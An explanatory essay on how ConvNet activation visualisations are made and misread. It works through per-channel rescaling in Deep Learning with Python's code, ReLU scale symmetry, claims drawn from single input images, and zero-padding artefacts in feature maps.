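# The limits of activation visualisation as explanation: rescaled channels, chosen images and over-read feature maps

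## What a feature map is and how it is turned into a picture

An activation visualisation is a picture of numbers from inside an image-recognition network. The network passes a photograph through a series of layers and ends with a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "dog". Every layer produces thousands of numbers, and a programmer can display the numbers from any layer as small images. People do this to find out what a network has learned, to debug it, or to explain its decisions in fields like medical imaging, where the software works alongside a human expert.

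Convolutional neural networks, or ConvNets, came to prominence in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's group won the ImageNet challenge, a competition in labelling photographs. Ways of visualising their insides have multiplied since 2013. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, says that other deep networks may be black boxes to some degree but ConvNets are not, because they learn visual concepts, which can be drawn. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what exactly the drawings contain, which is easiest to see by making one by hand.

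### A convolution by hand

To a computer, a greyscale picture is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, with higher numbers for brighter pixels. In this five-by-five picture a bright vertical stripe on a dark ground fades out towards the bottom:

```
1   1   9   9   1
1   1   9   9   1
1   1   9   9   1
1   1   5   5   1
1   1   1   1   1
```

A filter is a small grid of weights. The following one is a textbook vertical-edge filter:

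```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

Convolution means sliding the filter over the picture and doing the same sum at every stop. Lay the filter on the top-left corner, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it, and add up the nine products. The right-hand column of that patch holds three 9s and the left-hand column three 1s, while the zeros cancel the middle column, so the sum is 27 − 3 = 24. Then move the filter one pixel to the right and repeat. A three-by-three window fits into a five-by-five grid at nine positions, which gives nine numbers:

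```
24   24   -24
20   20   -20
12   12   -12
```

The positive numbers come from the left edge of the stripe, where dark gives way to bright, and the negative ones from the right edge, where bright gives way to dark. (In signal processing, convolution involves flipping the filter first. Deep learning skips the flip, as *The Convolution Operation* explains, since the network learns its weights anyway and would simply learn them flipped.)

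A second operation usually follows. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone; Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, write it as max(x, 0). The grid becomes:

```
24   24   0
20   20   0
12   12   0
```

A feature map is the activations of one channel for one input, arranged in the positions they came from. The stripe's right edge does not appear in this one.

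Training sets a network's weights by adjusting them over many labelled pictures until the network labels them correctly more often. A layer has many filters, each with its own weights and its own output grid. The small network in Deep Learning with Python's *Image classification*, which sorts handwritten digits, applies 64 filters to a picture of 28 × 28 pixels and produces 64 grids of 26 × 26 numbers. Each grid is a channel, and the number of channels is the depth of that layer's output. People also call a layer deep when it is many steps from the input. The textbook uses "feature map" for both a single grid and the whole stack. The first sense matters for activation pictures, because each picture shows one channel.

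Most such networks shrink the grids between convolutions by max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small block, usually two by two. In the top-left block of the worked example, pooling keeps one 24 and discards the other 24 and both 20s. In the digit network, it cuts the 26 × 26 grids to 13 × 13. Pooling loses some information about position, but it makes each number in later layers depend on a larger piece of the original picture. Judging by the layer sizes, one activation in the digit network's third convolution depends on a patch of 18 × 18 pixels. Without pooling, the patch would be 7 × 7.

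The later filters are also much harder to interpret by eye than the one above. One can print the weights of a first-layer filter as a tiny image and see an edge or a blob in it. A filter in the digit network's second layer covers a three-by-three window in all 64 channels below it, so it has 576 weights, and these multiply the first layer's outputs, not pixels. Zeiler and Fergus observed that visualising features was common practice but mostly stopped at the first layer for this reason. In deeper layers, people draw a filter's output because its weights are close to unreadable.

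The digit network averages each of its 256 final grids to a single number. For each of the ten digits, it multiplies these averages by learned weights and adds the results. A softmax function then turns the ten totals into probabilities. What a channel in the final grids detects can affect the decision only through those weights.

### From numbers to colours

A feature map has no colours, so displaying it in colour requires a rule that turns 24 into one shade and 12 into another. *Colormap Normalization*, part of the documentation for the Python plotting library Matplotlib, describes scaling each number to a value between 0 and 1, then looking that value up in a colormap, an ordered strip of colours. The colormap determines whether high values appear white, yellow or red. The scaling matters more because it determines which values count as high.

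Unless the programmer sets a range, Matplotlib maps the lowest value it receives to 0 and the highest to 1. With a black-to-white colour scale, the worked feature map then appears as a white bar that fades to light grey (20 is 83% of the way up) and mid-grey (12 is halfway), next to a black column. For ordinary greyscale images, the Matplotlib documentation recommends a fixed range of 0 to 255. With that range, all nine values fall in the bottom tenth of the scale and the picture looks almost black. If the range is 0 to 10 instead, the values 24, 20 and 12 are all above the maximum, so they all appear white and the fading disappears.

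The scale does not have to be linear. One of Matplotlib's demonstrations plots a low hump with a spike about fifty times as tall on top of it. Both are visible on a logarithmic scale, but only the spike is visible on a linear one.

None of these pictures is wrong, and the choice between them doesn't affect the network, because its next layer multiplies the number 24 by a weight and doesn't use the shade. After a ReLU, the bottom of the scale has a natural meaning because activations can't fall below zero. They have no upper limit, so "bright" always means bright relative to a maximum that came from outside the network or from the numbers the programmer passed to the plotting function. Software often chooses that maximum without showing it to the user. The textbook's code for drawing whole layers rescales every channel separately, and Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025), in *ChannelExplorer*,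 list DeepVis, TensorFlow Playground and Quiver among the tools that normalise channels and display them directly.

### Four kinds of picture

Articles about ConvNets mix feature maps with other images that look as if they belonged to the same family. They answer different questions.

| Picture | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | One channel's activations for one input | Where in this picture was the channel active, and how strongly? |
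| Top-activating images | The dataset images that give a unit its highest activations | Which pictures in this collection drive the unit hardest? |
| Image synthesised by optimisation | Pixels that an algorithm has adjusted to raise a unit's activation | What sort of input would drive the unit hard, whether or not such a photograph exists? |
| Attribution heatmap | A score for each region of one input, relative to one label | Which parts of this picture counted towards this label? |

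The term "feature visualization" is ambiguous. Zeiler and Fergus used it as the heading for a display of top-activating image patches. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article mostly about images made by optimisation, mentions in a side note that the literature had also used the phrase for attribution.

Top-activating images are photographs or pieces of them, and a photograph contains many things. Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of channels and showed the patches from the ImageNet validation set that produced each channel's nine strongest activations. Beside each patch they placed a reconstruction, made by running that one activation backwards through the layers to the pixels. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions pointed to the grass behind the objects as the common feature. A reader with only the patches would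 probably have looked for a pattern in the objects.

In the textbook's version, a synthesised image starts as random noise rather than a photograph. Each of thirty steps then adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the chosen filter's average activation. For one filter in the Xception network, this produced horizontal lines that the chapter describes as somewhat water-like or fur-like. The method is meant to remove things that merely accompany the cause of the activation in real photographs. But in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, people who saw such images predicted a unit's behaviour no better than people who saw dataset samples.

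Feature maps and attribution heatmaps are especially easy to confuse because both can look like coarse blobs of colour over a photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on combining these techniques, uses "heatmap" both for one channel's activations displayed over the input image and for a saliency map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the output. Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, takes all the channels of a late layer and measures how much the score for a chosen label would change if each channel's activations rose a little. It then weights each channel by that sensitivity and combines them into one map. A plain feature map is computed without this weighting, so it contains no information about the label.

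According to the same 2018 article, there was no clearly right way to do attribution, and there was some reason to think that every existing way was slightly wrong. Unlike a feature map, though, attribution is at least an attempt to explain why a network assigned a label.

### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who looks at a feature map may come away with any of these:

1. The channel was active here.
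2. The channel detects X.
3. The network decided as it did because of X.

Anyone with the weights and the input picture can check the claim about activity by repeating the arithmetic. In the worked example, the channel's value was 24 at the top left and 0 all down the right-hand side. Apart from a programming error, only the rule that assigns colours to these values can mislead the reader.

Saying that a channel detects X means predicting that, even in images not yet tested, it will be active when X is present and quiet when X is absent. Writers easily slip from describing a channel's activity to making this broader claim. Deep Learning with Python describes the grid of values as the filter's "response" over the input, which is just the activity, and then in a caption as "a 2D map of the presence of a pattern", which assumes that the pattern is known and that the response tracks it. In a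 later chapter, it plots the sixth channel of a cats-and-dogs network for one photograph of a cat and says that the channel "appears to encode a diagonal edge detector". In an opening figure with seven images from five classes, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues give a channel "for dogs' eyes" as an example of what their tool can find. Both descriptions are hedged (the *ChannelExplorer* caption has "may encode") and both may be correct, but the evidence shown for them is limited to these images.

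Even for the hand-made filter, whose nine weights are all visible, the name "vertical-edge detector" is inaccurate. It is too broad because, after the ReLU, the channel ignores every edge with its bright side on the left. It is also too narrow, because the channel responds to diagonal edges as well. A diagonal edge with rows 1 1 9, then 1 9 9, then 9 9 9 scores 16, more than the 12 that the filter gives to the fading end of a vertical stripe. The score of 12 is also ambiguous, since it could come from a strong edge that breaks off half-way down the window or a fainter edge that runs its full height. Nobody can do this check by eye for a filter with 576 weights that takes its input from 64 other filters.

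The claim about the decision is stronger still, because it requires X to have affected the output. The feature map in the worked example could be one of the final grids of the digit network. Its nine numbers average about 12.4. If the weight from this channel to the digit 7 is 0.5, the channel adds 6.2 to the score for 7. If the weight is zero, the channel adds nothing, and if the weight is negative, it lowers the score. The picture of the feature map is the same in all three cases.

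It is easy to read too much into even a heatmap that does take the label into account. The textbook applies Grad-CAM to a photograph of two African elephants, which Xception labels correctly with a probability of about 90%, against under 2% for "Indian elephant". The heatmap highlights the calf's ears, and the chapter concludes that this is "probably" how the network tells the two species apart. That may well be right, but the heatmap only gives a location and doesn't show whether the ears' size, outline or texture mattered. The chapter doesn't compute a matching heatmap for "Indian elephant" or alter the ears to see whether the label changes.

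Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture and, for each position, recorded both the activity of the most active fifth-layer channel and the probability of the correct label. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the two measurements agreed. The channel responded most strongly to the dog's face, and covering the face changed the network's label to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active channel responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct label most. In a third picture, which contained several objects, the channel responded to human faces, while the label depended on the dog. Their explanation is that the classifier uses many feature maps, so the most active one need not determine the label. Three pictures are too few to show how often this happens, but in two of them a reader who took the most active feature map as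 the reason for the label would have been wrong.

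## Rescaling each channel: what the colours stop showing

In many pictures of whole layers, the software rescales each channel by that channel's own statistics before assigning colours. Bright then means strong for that channel in that photograph, so a bright area may not show that the channel was strongly active there. A channel that never rises above 0.02 can look exactly like one that reaches 20.

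### The textbook's code, line by line

The third edition (2025) of François Chollet's Deep Learning with Python has a figure showing all 1,472 channels in the nine convolution and pooling layers of a small cats-and-dogs network. The same code prepares each channel. Unless the channel's numbers add up to zero, the code subtracts their mean from each number, divides by their standard deviation (a measure of how far the numbers typically lie from their mean), multiplies by 64 and adds 128. It then changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 255 to 255, and drops the fractions.

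The hand-made feature map from the previous section has two columns of 24, 20 and 12 and a column of zeros. Its mean is 12.4 and its standard deviation 9.7, so the four values change as follows:

| Step | 24 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | 11.6 | 7.6 | −0.4 | −12.4 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 1.19 | 0.78 | −0.05 | −1.28 |
| Multiply by 64 | 76.3 | 49.9 | −2.9 | −82.1 |
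| Add 128 | 204.3 | 177.9 | 125.1 | 45.9 |
| Clip and drop fractions | 204 | 177 | 125 | 45 |

The number 128 is the middle of the range and 64 is a quarter of it, so a channel's average activation lands in the middle and the range ends about two standard deviations to either side. The chapter uses the same recipe to display an image synthesised by optimisation. The recipe gives good contrast in both cases, but for a feature map the division removes the original units.

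The code then lays the tiles side by side, separated by one-cell gaps filled with zeros, and passes the sheet to Matplotlib without setting a range, so Matplotlib stretches the values again by default. This second stretch rarely matters, since the gaps contain 0 and some cell in the layer nearly always reaches 255. The palette runs from dark purple through teal to yellow. The figure has no colour bar, and adding one wouldn't help much, because 204 stands for 24 in the tile above and for some other number in the next tile. To recover the activations, a reader would need the mean and standard deviation of every channel.

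The notebook for the first edition of Deep Learning with Python has the same arithmetic, with a comment saying that it makes the feature "visually palatable". The third edition's comment describes the operation more exactly, as a normalisation to the range 0 to 255, but is less informative about the reason for it. The later code also fixes some faults. The first edition didn't check for all-zero channels, so it divided zero by zero, and the notebook still displays the resulting warning. It also didn't copy the grid, so the arithmetic overwrote the stored activations, and anyone who looked them up after drawing the figure would have found the rescaled values.

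### Why 0.02 and 20 look the same

Write *a* for an activation, *m* for the channel's mean and *s* for its standard deviation. Before clipping, the displayed value is

```
d = 128 + 64 × (a − m) / s
```

Multiplying every activation in the channel by a positive number *c* changes the mean to *cm* and the standard deviation to *cs*, so the fraction becomes (*ca* − *cm*) / *cs*. The *c* cancels, so the picture does not change.

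A channel whose four cells hold 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.0071. The code converts these values to 37, 128, 128 and 218. It produces the same four numbers for a channel holding 0, 10, 10 and 20, whose activations are a thousand times as large.

Adding a constant makes no difference either, because the subtraction removes it. A channel with values 100, 101, 101 and 102 gives the same four shades. That channel is strongly active everywhere and hardly varies, whereas each of the other two is completely off in one cell, but nobody could tell this from the pictures.

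Min–max scaling, the common alternative, subtracts the channel's lowest value and divides by the distance from lowest to highest. The same cancellation happens, and all three example channels come out as 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Matplotlib does this by default, so *Deep Learning with Python* uses min–max scaling when it plots the sixth channel of the first layer on its own, just before the big figure. The big figure then draws the same channel under a different rule. *Visualizing Feature Maps from VGG16 and ResNet50 in PyTorch* (Cerar, 2025), a programming tutorial, draws up to 64 channels per layer with a separate plotting call for each, so every tile gets its own range. Again, there is no colour bar.

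Researchers do this too. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), a paper on finding misleading features that networks rely on, scales a single feature map from 0 to 1 and lays it over the photograph in a rainbow palette. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018), Webb, Lei and colleagues show 32 channels of a network that sorts white blood cells, and state in the caption that they normalised each channel separately. Readers therefore know not to compare brightness between tiles, although the original sizes are still missing.

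The two rules produce different images when a channel has a spike. Suppose a 9 × 9 grid has one cell at 100, forty at 5 and forty at zero. Min–max scaling puts the weakly active cells at 12 out of 255, which is hard to tell from the zeros. The textbook's rule puts them at 135 and the zeros at 106, so the faint region is visible. But the textbook's rule can hide differences between strong activations. If the grid instead has one cell at 100, one at 25 and zeros elsewhere, the rule puts both active cells at 255, although one is four times as strong as the other. Min–max scaling puts them at 255 and 63.

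Every value more than about two standard deviations above its channel's mean gets the same yellow. No more than about a fifth of a channel's cells can be that high, whatever the distribution, but these are the channel's strongest activations, and readers look at them first.

### Where zero goes

Since zero has a fixed meaning after a ReLU, it would be useful if it always had the same colour. Setting *a* to 0 in the formula shows that it doesn't:

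```
shade of zero = 128 − 64 × m / s
```

How dark an inactive cell looks depends on the other cells in its channel. In the simplest case, a share *p* of the cells is active, all equally strongly, and the rest are at zero. The ratio *m*/*s* is then the square root of *p*/(1 − *p*), however strong the activity is. The table gives the shades for a few shares. The entry with 81 cells matches the last pooling layer in the textbook's network, whose grids measure 9 × 9.

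| Active cells | Shade of the inactive cells | Shade of the active cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| 1 of 81 | 120 | 255 |
| A quarter | 91 | 238 |
| Half | 64 | 192 |
| Nine tenths | 0 | 149 |

In the textbook's palette, the eighty inactive cells in the second row are teal, and the active cells in the last row are a slightly greener teal. Someone who scans the sheet and takes teal to mean moderate activity will be wrong about the second-row channel. A channel that is active nearly everywhere also looks duller than one that is active at the same strength in half its cells.

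The rule also makes the shade jump when a channel stops being all zero. An all-zero channel gets shade 0, which is dark purple. If one of its 81 cells rises to 0.0001, the other eighty go from shade 0 to 120, even though their values are still zero. A completely dark tile therefore reliably shows one thing about the size of the activations, which is that they were all zero. Chollet's remark that deeper layers have more blank filters for the cat picture rests on this. A tile that isn't dark could still belong to a channel with almost no activity.

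Even all-zero channels look different in different software, because min–max scaling would divide by zero and programmers have to work around that. Cerar's min–max function, which the tutorial applies to summary images of a layer, adds a tiny constant to the divisor, so an all-zero channel would come out as 0. A notebook on Observable (2018), a platform for interactive code, adds the constant to the channel's minimum instead. For an all-zero channel, the top and bottom of the fraction are then the same tiny negative number, so every cell would get 1, the highest value on the scale.

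### Why the raw numbers are no fairer

There is a good argument, based on the ReLU, against having software leave the activations unchanged and put a whole layer on one scale.

Multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive number α multiplies its output by α (ReLU(α*z*) = α ReLU(*z*)). Suppose a programmer multiplies a filter's weights by 1,000, along with its bias, a constant that the layer adds before the ReLU. Every value in the filter's feature map becomes 1,000 times as large, whatever the picture. The programmer then divides the weights that the next layer applies to this channel by 1,000. The next layer receives the same contributions as before, so the network gives the same answer to every picture.

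Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, derive this rescaling symmetry for pairs of layers and apply it channel by channel in convolutional networks. It still holds with max pooling between the layers, because multiplying a set of numbers by a positive factor multiplies their maximum by the same factor. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends its treatment of the symmetry to networks with pooling and with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. Since each channel can have its own factor, infinitely many versions of a network compute the same function from pictures to labels. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls this family the function's scale orbit. The versions differ in how large their channels' activations are, but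 a user of the network could not observe any difference between them.

A large activation isn't necessarily an important one. If one channel peaks at 0.02 and has an outgoing weight of 500, and another peaks at 20 and has an outgoing weight of 0.01, then at their peaks the first adds 10 to the next layer's sum and the second adds 0.2. On a shared scale from 0 to 20 with 256 shades, the first channel's peak is a quarter of one shade, which rounds down to black, so the channel looks inactive even though its peak effect is fifty times larger.

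Engineers had the same problem when they compressed networks for phones, because weights stored as 8-bit numbers can take only 256 levels, as in the picture. Nagel and colleagues give the example of two channels, one with weights between −128 and 128 and the other with weights between −0.5 and 0.5. On a shared 8-bit scale, all the weights in the second channel become zero. They plot an early layer of MobileNetV2, a trained image classifier, where the ranges differ strongly from channel to channel. They also cite an earlier result by Krishnamoorthi, in which converting this network to 8 bits cut its accuracy on ImageNet from 70.9% to 0.1%, and giving each channel its own scale restored most of it. Their own remedy is the rescaling trick, with factors chosen to even out the ranges, which leaves the uncompressed network's output unchanged. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021)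 describes the same procedure for the same network. These results show that training can leave neighbouring channels on very different scales, although the ranges are of weights and so don't directly show how far apart the feature maps are.

Pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it smaller, provides similar evidence. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, said that treating small weights or features as less informative was widespread practice, and proposed a method that doesn't depend critically on this assumption. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested a related pruning method, which keeps the units whose activations vary most across inputs. Asiaee multiplied units by factors between 0.01 and 100, adjusted their outgoing weights so that every network still computed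 the same function, and ran the method on the resulting networks. The overlap between the sets of units it kept (the units in both sets as a share of the units in either) fell to 0.35, close to the one third expected from random choice. A score that multiplies each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights picked identical sets every time, because the factors cancel. The experiment shows that rescaling can change which units vary most without changing the network's function, but because Asiaee imposed the factors deliberately, it doesn't show how misleading raw size is in an ordinary trained network.

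This is a real defence of per-channel normalisation, because dividing by a channel's own spread removes a quantity that the network's behaviour doesn't pin down. The defence has limits, though. It covers the division and not the subtraction. Multiplying a channel by a positive number leaves its zeros at zero, so zero could keep a fixed colour without any loss of fairness between channels. (Nagel and colleagues do shift some channels and correct the next layer's bias, but only by an amount that the channel should exceed on nearly every input.)

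The argument also doesn't justify using a new scale for every picture. Rescaling a channel multiplies its activations by the same factor for all inputs, so if the channel reaches 0.02 for one photograph and 0.01 for another, the ratio is two to one in every equivalent version of the network. Normalising each picture separately removes that ratio too, which is needed to tell whether the channel responds more strongly to cats.

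### What other scales keep and lose

| Scale | What it keeps | What it loses | Same picture after ReLU rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of each channel in one picture | Pattern within the channel, including faint regions | Size, the place of zero, differences among the strongest cells | Yes |
| Min–max of each channel in one picture | Pattern within the channel, including its peaks | Size, faint regions next to a spike | Yes |
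| One range for a whole layer | Relative size of the layer's channels | Pattern in channels with small numbers | No |
| One range per channel, fixed over a dataset | How strong the activity is for this channel compared with other pictures | Comparison of one channel with another | Yes |

The Observable notebook has a checkbox that switches between two of these rows, a separate range for each channel and a single range for the whole layer. If a tile is full of structure with its own range but black with the layer's range, its values are small compared with the rest of the layer, though the user can't tell from this whether they matter.

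A shared range can also span several layers. *CAManim* (2023) animates attribution heatmaps, one per layer, in a local and a global version. The local version gives each layer its own range, to show what goes on inside that layer. The global version uses a single range for the whole network, to show which layer has the strongest activation for a given label. For an early block of the network DenseNet161, the global heatmap looks like a washed-out copy of the local one.

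The teaching tool *CNN 101* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) shows zero as white, negative numbers as red and positive ones as blue. This makes the effect of a ReLU visible, because all the red disappears from one layer to the next. The effect would be much harder to see under the textbook's rule, which gives cells below the mean the lower shades whether or not any number is negative. A menu lets the user choose which group of layers shares a colour range. *CNN Explainer* (2020), the successor to *CNN 101*, keeps this menu and adds a permanent legend for the colours.

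A heatmap can mislead when zero doesn't get the palette's neutral colour. *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation of Zennit, a library for attribution heatmaps, shows this with a ripple pattern whose values run from −0.5 to 1. With a blue-white-red palette, the library's default min–max scaling puts white at 0.25, so zero looks blue and the pattern seems mostly negative. Making the range symmetric around zero fixes this.

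A range fixed over a dataset seems the best of the four for finding out what a channel responds to. The software would run many pictures through the network, record each channel's highest activation, and draw every map of that channel on a scale from zero to that maximum. A channel that reaches 20 somewhere in the dataset but only 2 for the cat would peak at a tenth of full brightness. The method needs a dataset, and the scale depends on which one is used. A single picture with an unusually high activation can also darken the channel's maps for all the others, which is a reason to use a high percentile instead of the maximum. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues allow the same comparison through layout. One view in their tool has a row for each channel and a column for each input image, so the user can look along a row to see whether a channel is active for all the pictures of one class.

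None of these ranges makes channels comparable in a way that reflects how the network uses them. One possible method, suggested by Asiaee's score, is to multiply each feature map by the size of its outgoing weights before putting the whole layer on one scale. The two channels from the earlier example would then peak at 10 and 0.2 in every equivalent version of the network. This would still only describe a channel's contribution to the next layer. Testing whether the final answer depends on that channel requires an intervention such as ablation.

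In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested three palettes for attribution heatmaps on 455 people recruited online. Participants looked at 16 pictures with heatmaps and judged whether the network had labelled each picture correctly. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely above chance, with an average confidence of 73%. The palette seemed to affect how the task felt. People with visual impairments were less confident than the others under all three palettes, and the gap was wider with Cividis, a palette designed for colour-blind readers, than with plain blue-white-red. Labarta and colleagues report that the palettes made no significant difference to accuracy, but their printed tests compare people with and without impairments under each palette, not one palette with another. Accuracy was also so close to chance that a bad palette could hardly have lowered it. The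 study varied only the colours, not the range of numbers behind them, so it doesn't show how often people mistake a stretched channel for a strong one.

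## What one input image can and cannot show

A channel is a function that takes an image and returns a grid of activations. Even on an ideal colour scale, a feature map shows only the channel's output for one image. If we know only that a function turns 3 into 9, it might square its input, triple it or add six. Similarly, many different functions could produce the same feature map from one cat photograph.

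Suppose a channel is active on the cat's ear. Calling it an ear detector implies that it is active whenever an ear is present, and only then. With this photograph, we can test that claim only on one or two ears and whatever else is in the frame.

The ear also has several properties at once. It is pointed and furry, it belongs to a cat, it is probably in the upper half of the picture, and its outline may contrast sharply with the wall behind it. A channel that responds to any one of these could produce the same feature map. Telling these possibilities apart requires pictures that have some of the properties without the others, such as a cat lying upside down, a fur coat, or a paper triangle against the same wall.

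How much one photograph can show also depends on the layer. The textbook's cats-and-dogs network applies each first-layer filter at 178 × 178 positions, so one picture tests the filter on 31,684 patches of 3 × 3 pixels. In the last convolutional layer, each channel has only 49 activations. Judging by the layer sizes, each depends on a patch of 78 × 78 pixels, and only four such patches fit in the picture without overlapping. One photograph is therefore a fairly large sample for an early filter but a tiny one for a late filter, and even the 31,684 patches share the same lighting, colours and camera.

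### A diagonal edge, a green dot and a cat's ear

Chollet's "diagonal edge detector" is a first-layer channel, so his reading rests on the larger sample, and it is also easy to test. One could feed the network plain edges at every angle, with the bright side on the left and then on the right, along with flat patches of different colours. If the filter's weights don't sum to zero, flat patches can activate it too, and "edge detector" is at best an incomplete description. One could also skip the test images and print the filter's 27 weights, nine per colour, because among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one that activates the filter most has the same pattern as the weights.

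The chapter does neither, but other evidence makes the reading likely. Deep Learning with Python uses synthesised images to find simple directional edges and colours in the first layers of Xception, a different network. That shows edge detectors are common in early layers, but it doesn't test this channel.

The first edition of Deep Learning with Python makes a stronger claim using a picture of a different cat. Its notebook describes another first-layer channel as looking like a "bright green dot" detector, useful for encoding cat eyes. But the filter's window is only three pixels wide, so it never covers the whole dot unless the eye is tiny. The filter might respond just as well to a lawn. Testing it on pictures of lawns, green buttons and amber-eyed cats would largely show whether it responds to green dots, cat eyes or green in general. The third edition leaves the example out.

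According to the book, activations in the deeper layers begin to encode concepts such as "cat ear" and "cat eye". The network's task was to tell cats from dogs, but without a picture of a dog to compare, one picture of a cat can't show whether a channel that is active on a cat's ear would be less active on a dog's.

The chapter also says that more filters are blank in deeper layers, and that a blank filter means its pattern isn't in the picture. A filter could also be blank for every picture, for instance because its bias is so negative that the ReLU always returns zero. Running a few thousand varied pictures through the network would distinguish the two cases. The grids also shrink with depth, which makes blank channels more likely. If every activation independently had a 5% chance of being above zero, a channel with 49 positions would be blank about 8% of the time, while one with 31,684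 positions would almost never be blank. Real activations aren't independent, but the smaller grids alone could explain some of the increase in blank tiles.

*Deep Learning with Python* concludes from the same picture that features become more abstract with depth, and calls this an "important universal characteristic" of deep networks. One image of a cat and one small network can't show that it is universal. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence, comparing layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, using activations from a million photographs. An early layer mostly represented textures and simple patterns, a middle layer represented things that many classes share, like eyes, leaves and water, and the final layer was closer to the labels. Sand and water were separate in the middle layer, and both counted towards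 the label "sandbar". In a later layer, they seemed to have fused into one activation. Chollet's generalisation is therefore probably right for networks of this sort, but his figure is more an illustration of it than evidence for it.

### A hinge detector from one drawing

In *Kinematic analysis of structural mechanics based on convolutional neural network*, Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2024) trained a small network to sort drawings of bar frameworks into stable and unstable ones. For example, a triangle with hinged corners keeps its shape under load, but a hinged quadrilateral collapses. They then gave the network one test drawing and displayed the feature maps of the four filters in its first layer. They called it "clear" that the second channel should be a hinge detector and the fourth a bar detector.

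In these drawings, every hinge is a red circle and every bar is a black line. A channel that responds to red would light up at every hinge, and one that responds to dark pixels would light up along every bar. The filters also cover only 3 × 3 pixels of a 256-pixel-wide picture, so they could hardly respond to a whole hinge.

More pictures from the same dataset wouldn't show whether the second channel detects hinges or the colour red. Zhang and colleagues made all 17,496 pictures by scaling, rotating and shifting 24 structures, and red coincides with hinges throughout. The test needs drawings that separate the two, with blue hinges, red bars, or a red square far from any joint. If the channel doesn't respond to blue hinges but responds strongly along red bars, it detects red.

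Zhang and colleagues also synthesised an image to activate each filter, and found that the second channel responded most to red patches. They took this to mean that the channel extracts information about hinges, but the result fits "red detector" better. The difference matters little in practice for this dataset, where finding red is enough to find a hinge. The network also correctly classified 93.7% of the pictures of ten new structures, but a network that finds hinges by their colour could do that too, as long as the hinges stay red. The paper's only evidence for the bar detector is the feature map.

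### Moving things in front of a camera

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) used live webcam video instead of a single picture. Their software, DeepVis, shows all the channels of a layer live while the user moves objects around, covers them or puts them side by side. It comes with a network nearly identical to AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. For the fifth convolutional layer, DeepVis shows 256 grey tiles of 13 × 13 activations each. When the user selects a channel, it enlarges the tile and shows the nine training images that activated the channel most, along with several synthesised images.

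Channel 151 in that layer is their main example. All nine of its top-activating images show human faces, so someone who saw only those images would probably call it a human-face detector. But the channel also responded to a cat's face and to lions' faces. Yosinski and colleagues report that it kept responding when scale, pose, lighting and context changed, which users can check by moving about in front of the camera. ImageNet has no label for faces, though many of its photographs contain them. The researchers suggest that the network learned to detect faces because they help it identify other labels. This complicates Chollet's account a little, since a fairly deep channel can represent something that isn't one of the network's classes.

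Channel 2 responded most strongly to dog faces, and its top nine images were consistent with this. But in the screenshot that Yosinski and colleagues published, it also responded to flowers on a blanket. None of the nine images contains a flower, and the synthesised images give only a partial hint of one. The screenshot was enough to rule out that the channel responds only to dog faces, though no single image could establish a claim of that kind.

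The webcam makes it easy to change one thing at a time, which a still photograph doesn't allow. But Yosinski and colleagues report demonstrations, without counting how many faces the channel missed or how many other objects activated it. A channel that missed one face in three could still look convincing on screen. Users also choose what to hold up to the camera, and they tend to choose things they expect to work.

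They also found that activity in the last three layers depended heavily on tiny changes in the input. When the camera showed a person but nothing from the network's 1,000 classes, webcam noise alone often changed the output probabilities, and the two layers before the output were similarly unstable. The fifth convolutional layer was steadier. A picture of the activations in the last three layers may therefore not be typical even of the scene in front of the camera, let alone of other scenes.

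### Activity that comes from the border

Some of the activity in a feature map has nothing to do with what is in the photograph. To stop convolution from shrinking the grids, many networks add a border of zeros around each layer's input, a technique known as zero padding. The filter multiplies these zeros by its weights like any other numbers. Take a five-by-five picture in which every pixel is 9, add a border of zeros one pixel wide, and apply the vertical-edge filter from the first section. After the ReLU, the feature map is:

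```
18   0   0   0   0
27   0   0   0   0
27   0   0   0   0
27   0   0   0   0
18   0   0   0   0
```

The picture has no edges, but the feature map contains a vertical edge where the padding meets the picture. With a real photograph, a reader might mistake that edge for something in the background.

*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next, after the car had moved slightly. This contradicts the common assumption, repeated by Zhang and colleagues, that a ConvNet that has learned a pattern in one corner of an image can recognise it anywhere. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the detector's feature maps over many road scenes and found lines that matched nothing in the scenes. To see the lines better, they gave the network an all-zero image. The first layer's average map was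 constant, as it should be. In the second layer's map, the outermost ring of values differed from the rest, because the first layer's biases had made its outputs non-zero while the padding was still zero. The ring grew thicker in later layers, and from about the eighth layer the lines spread inwards.

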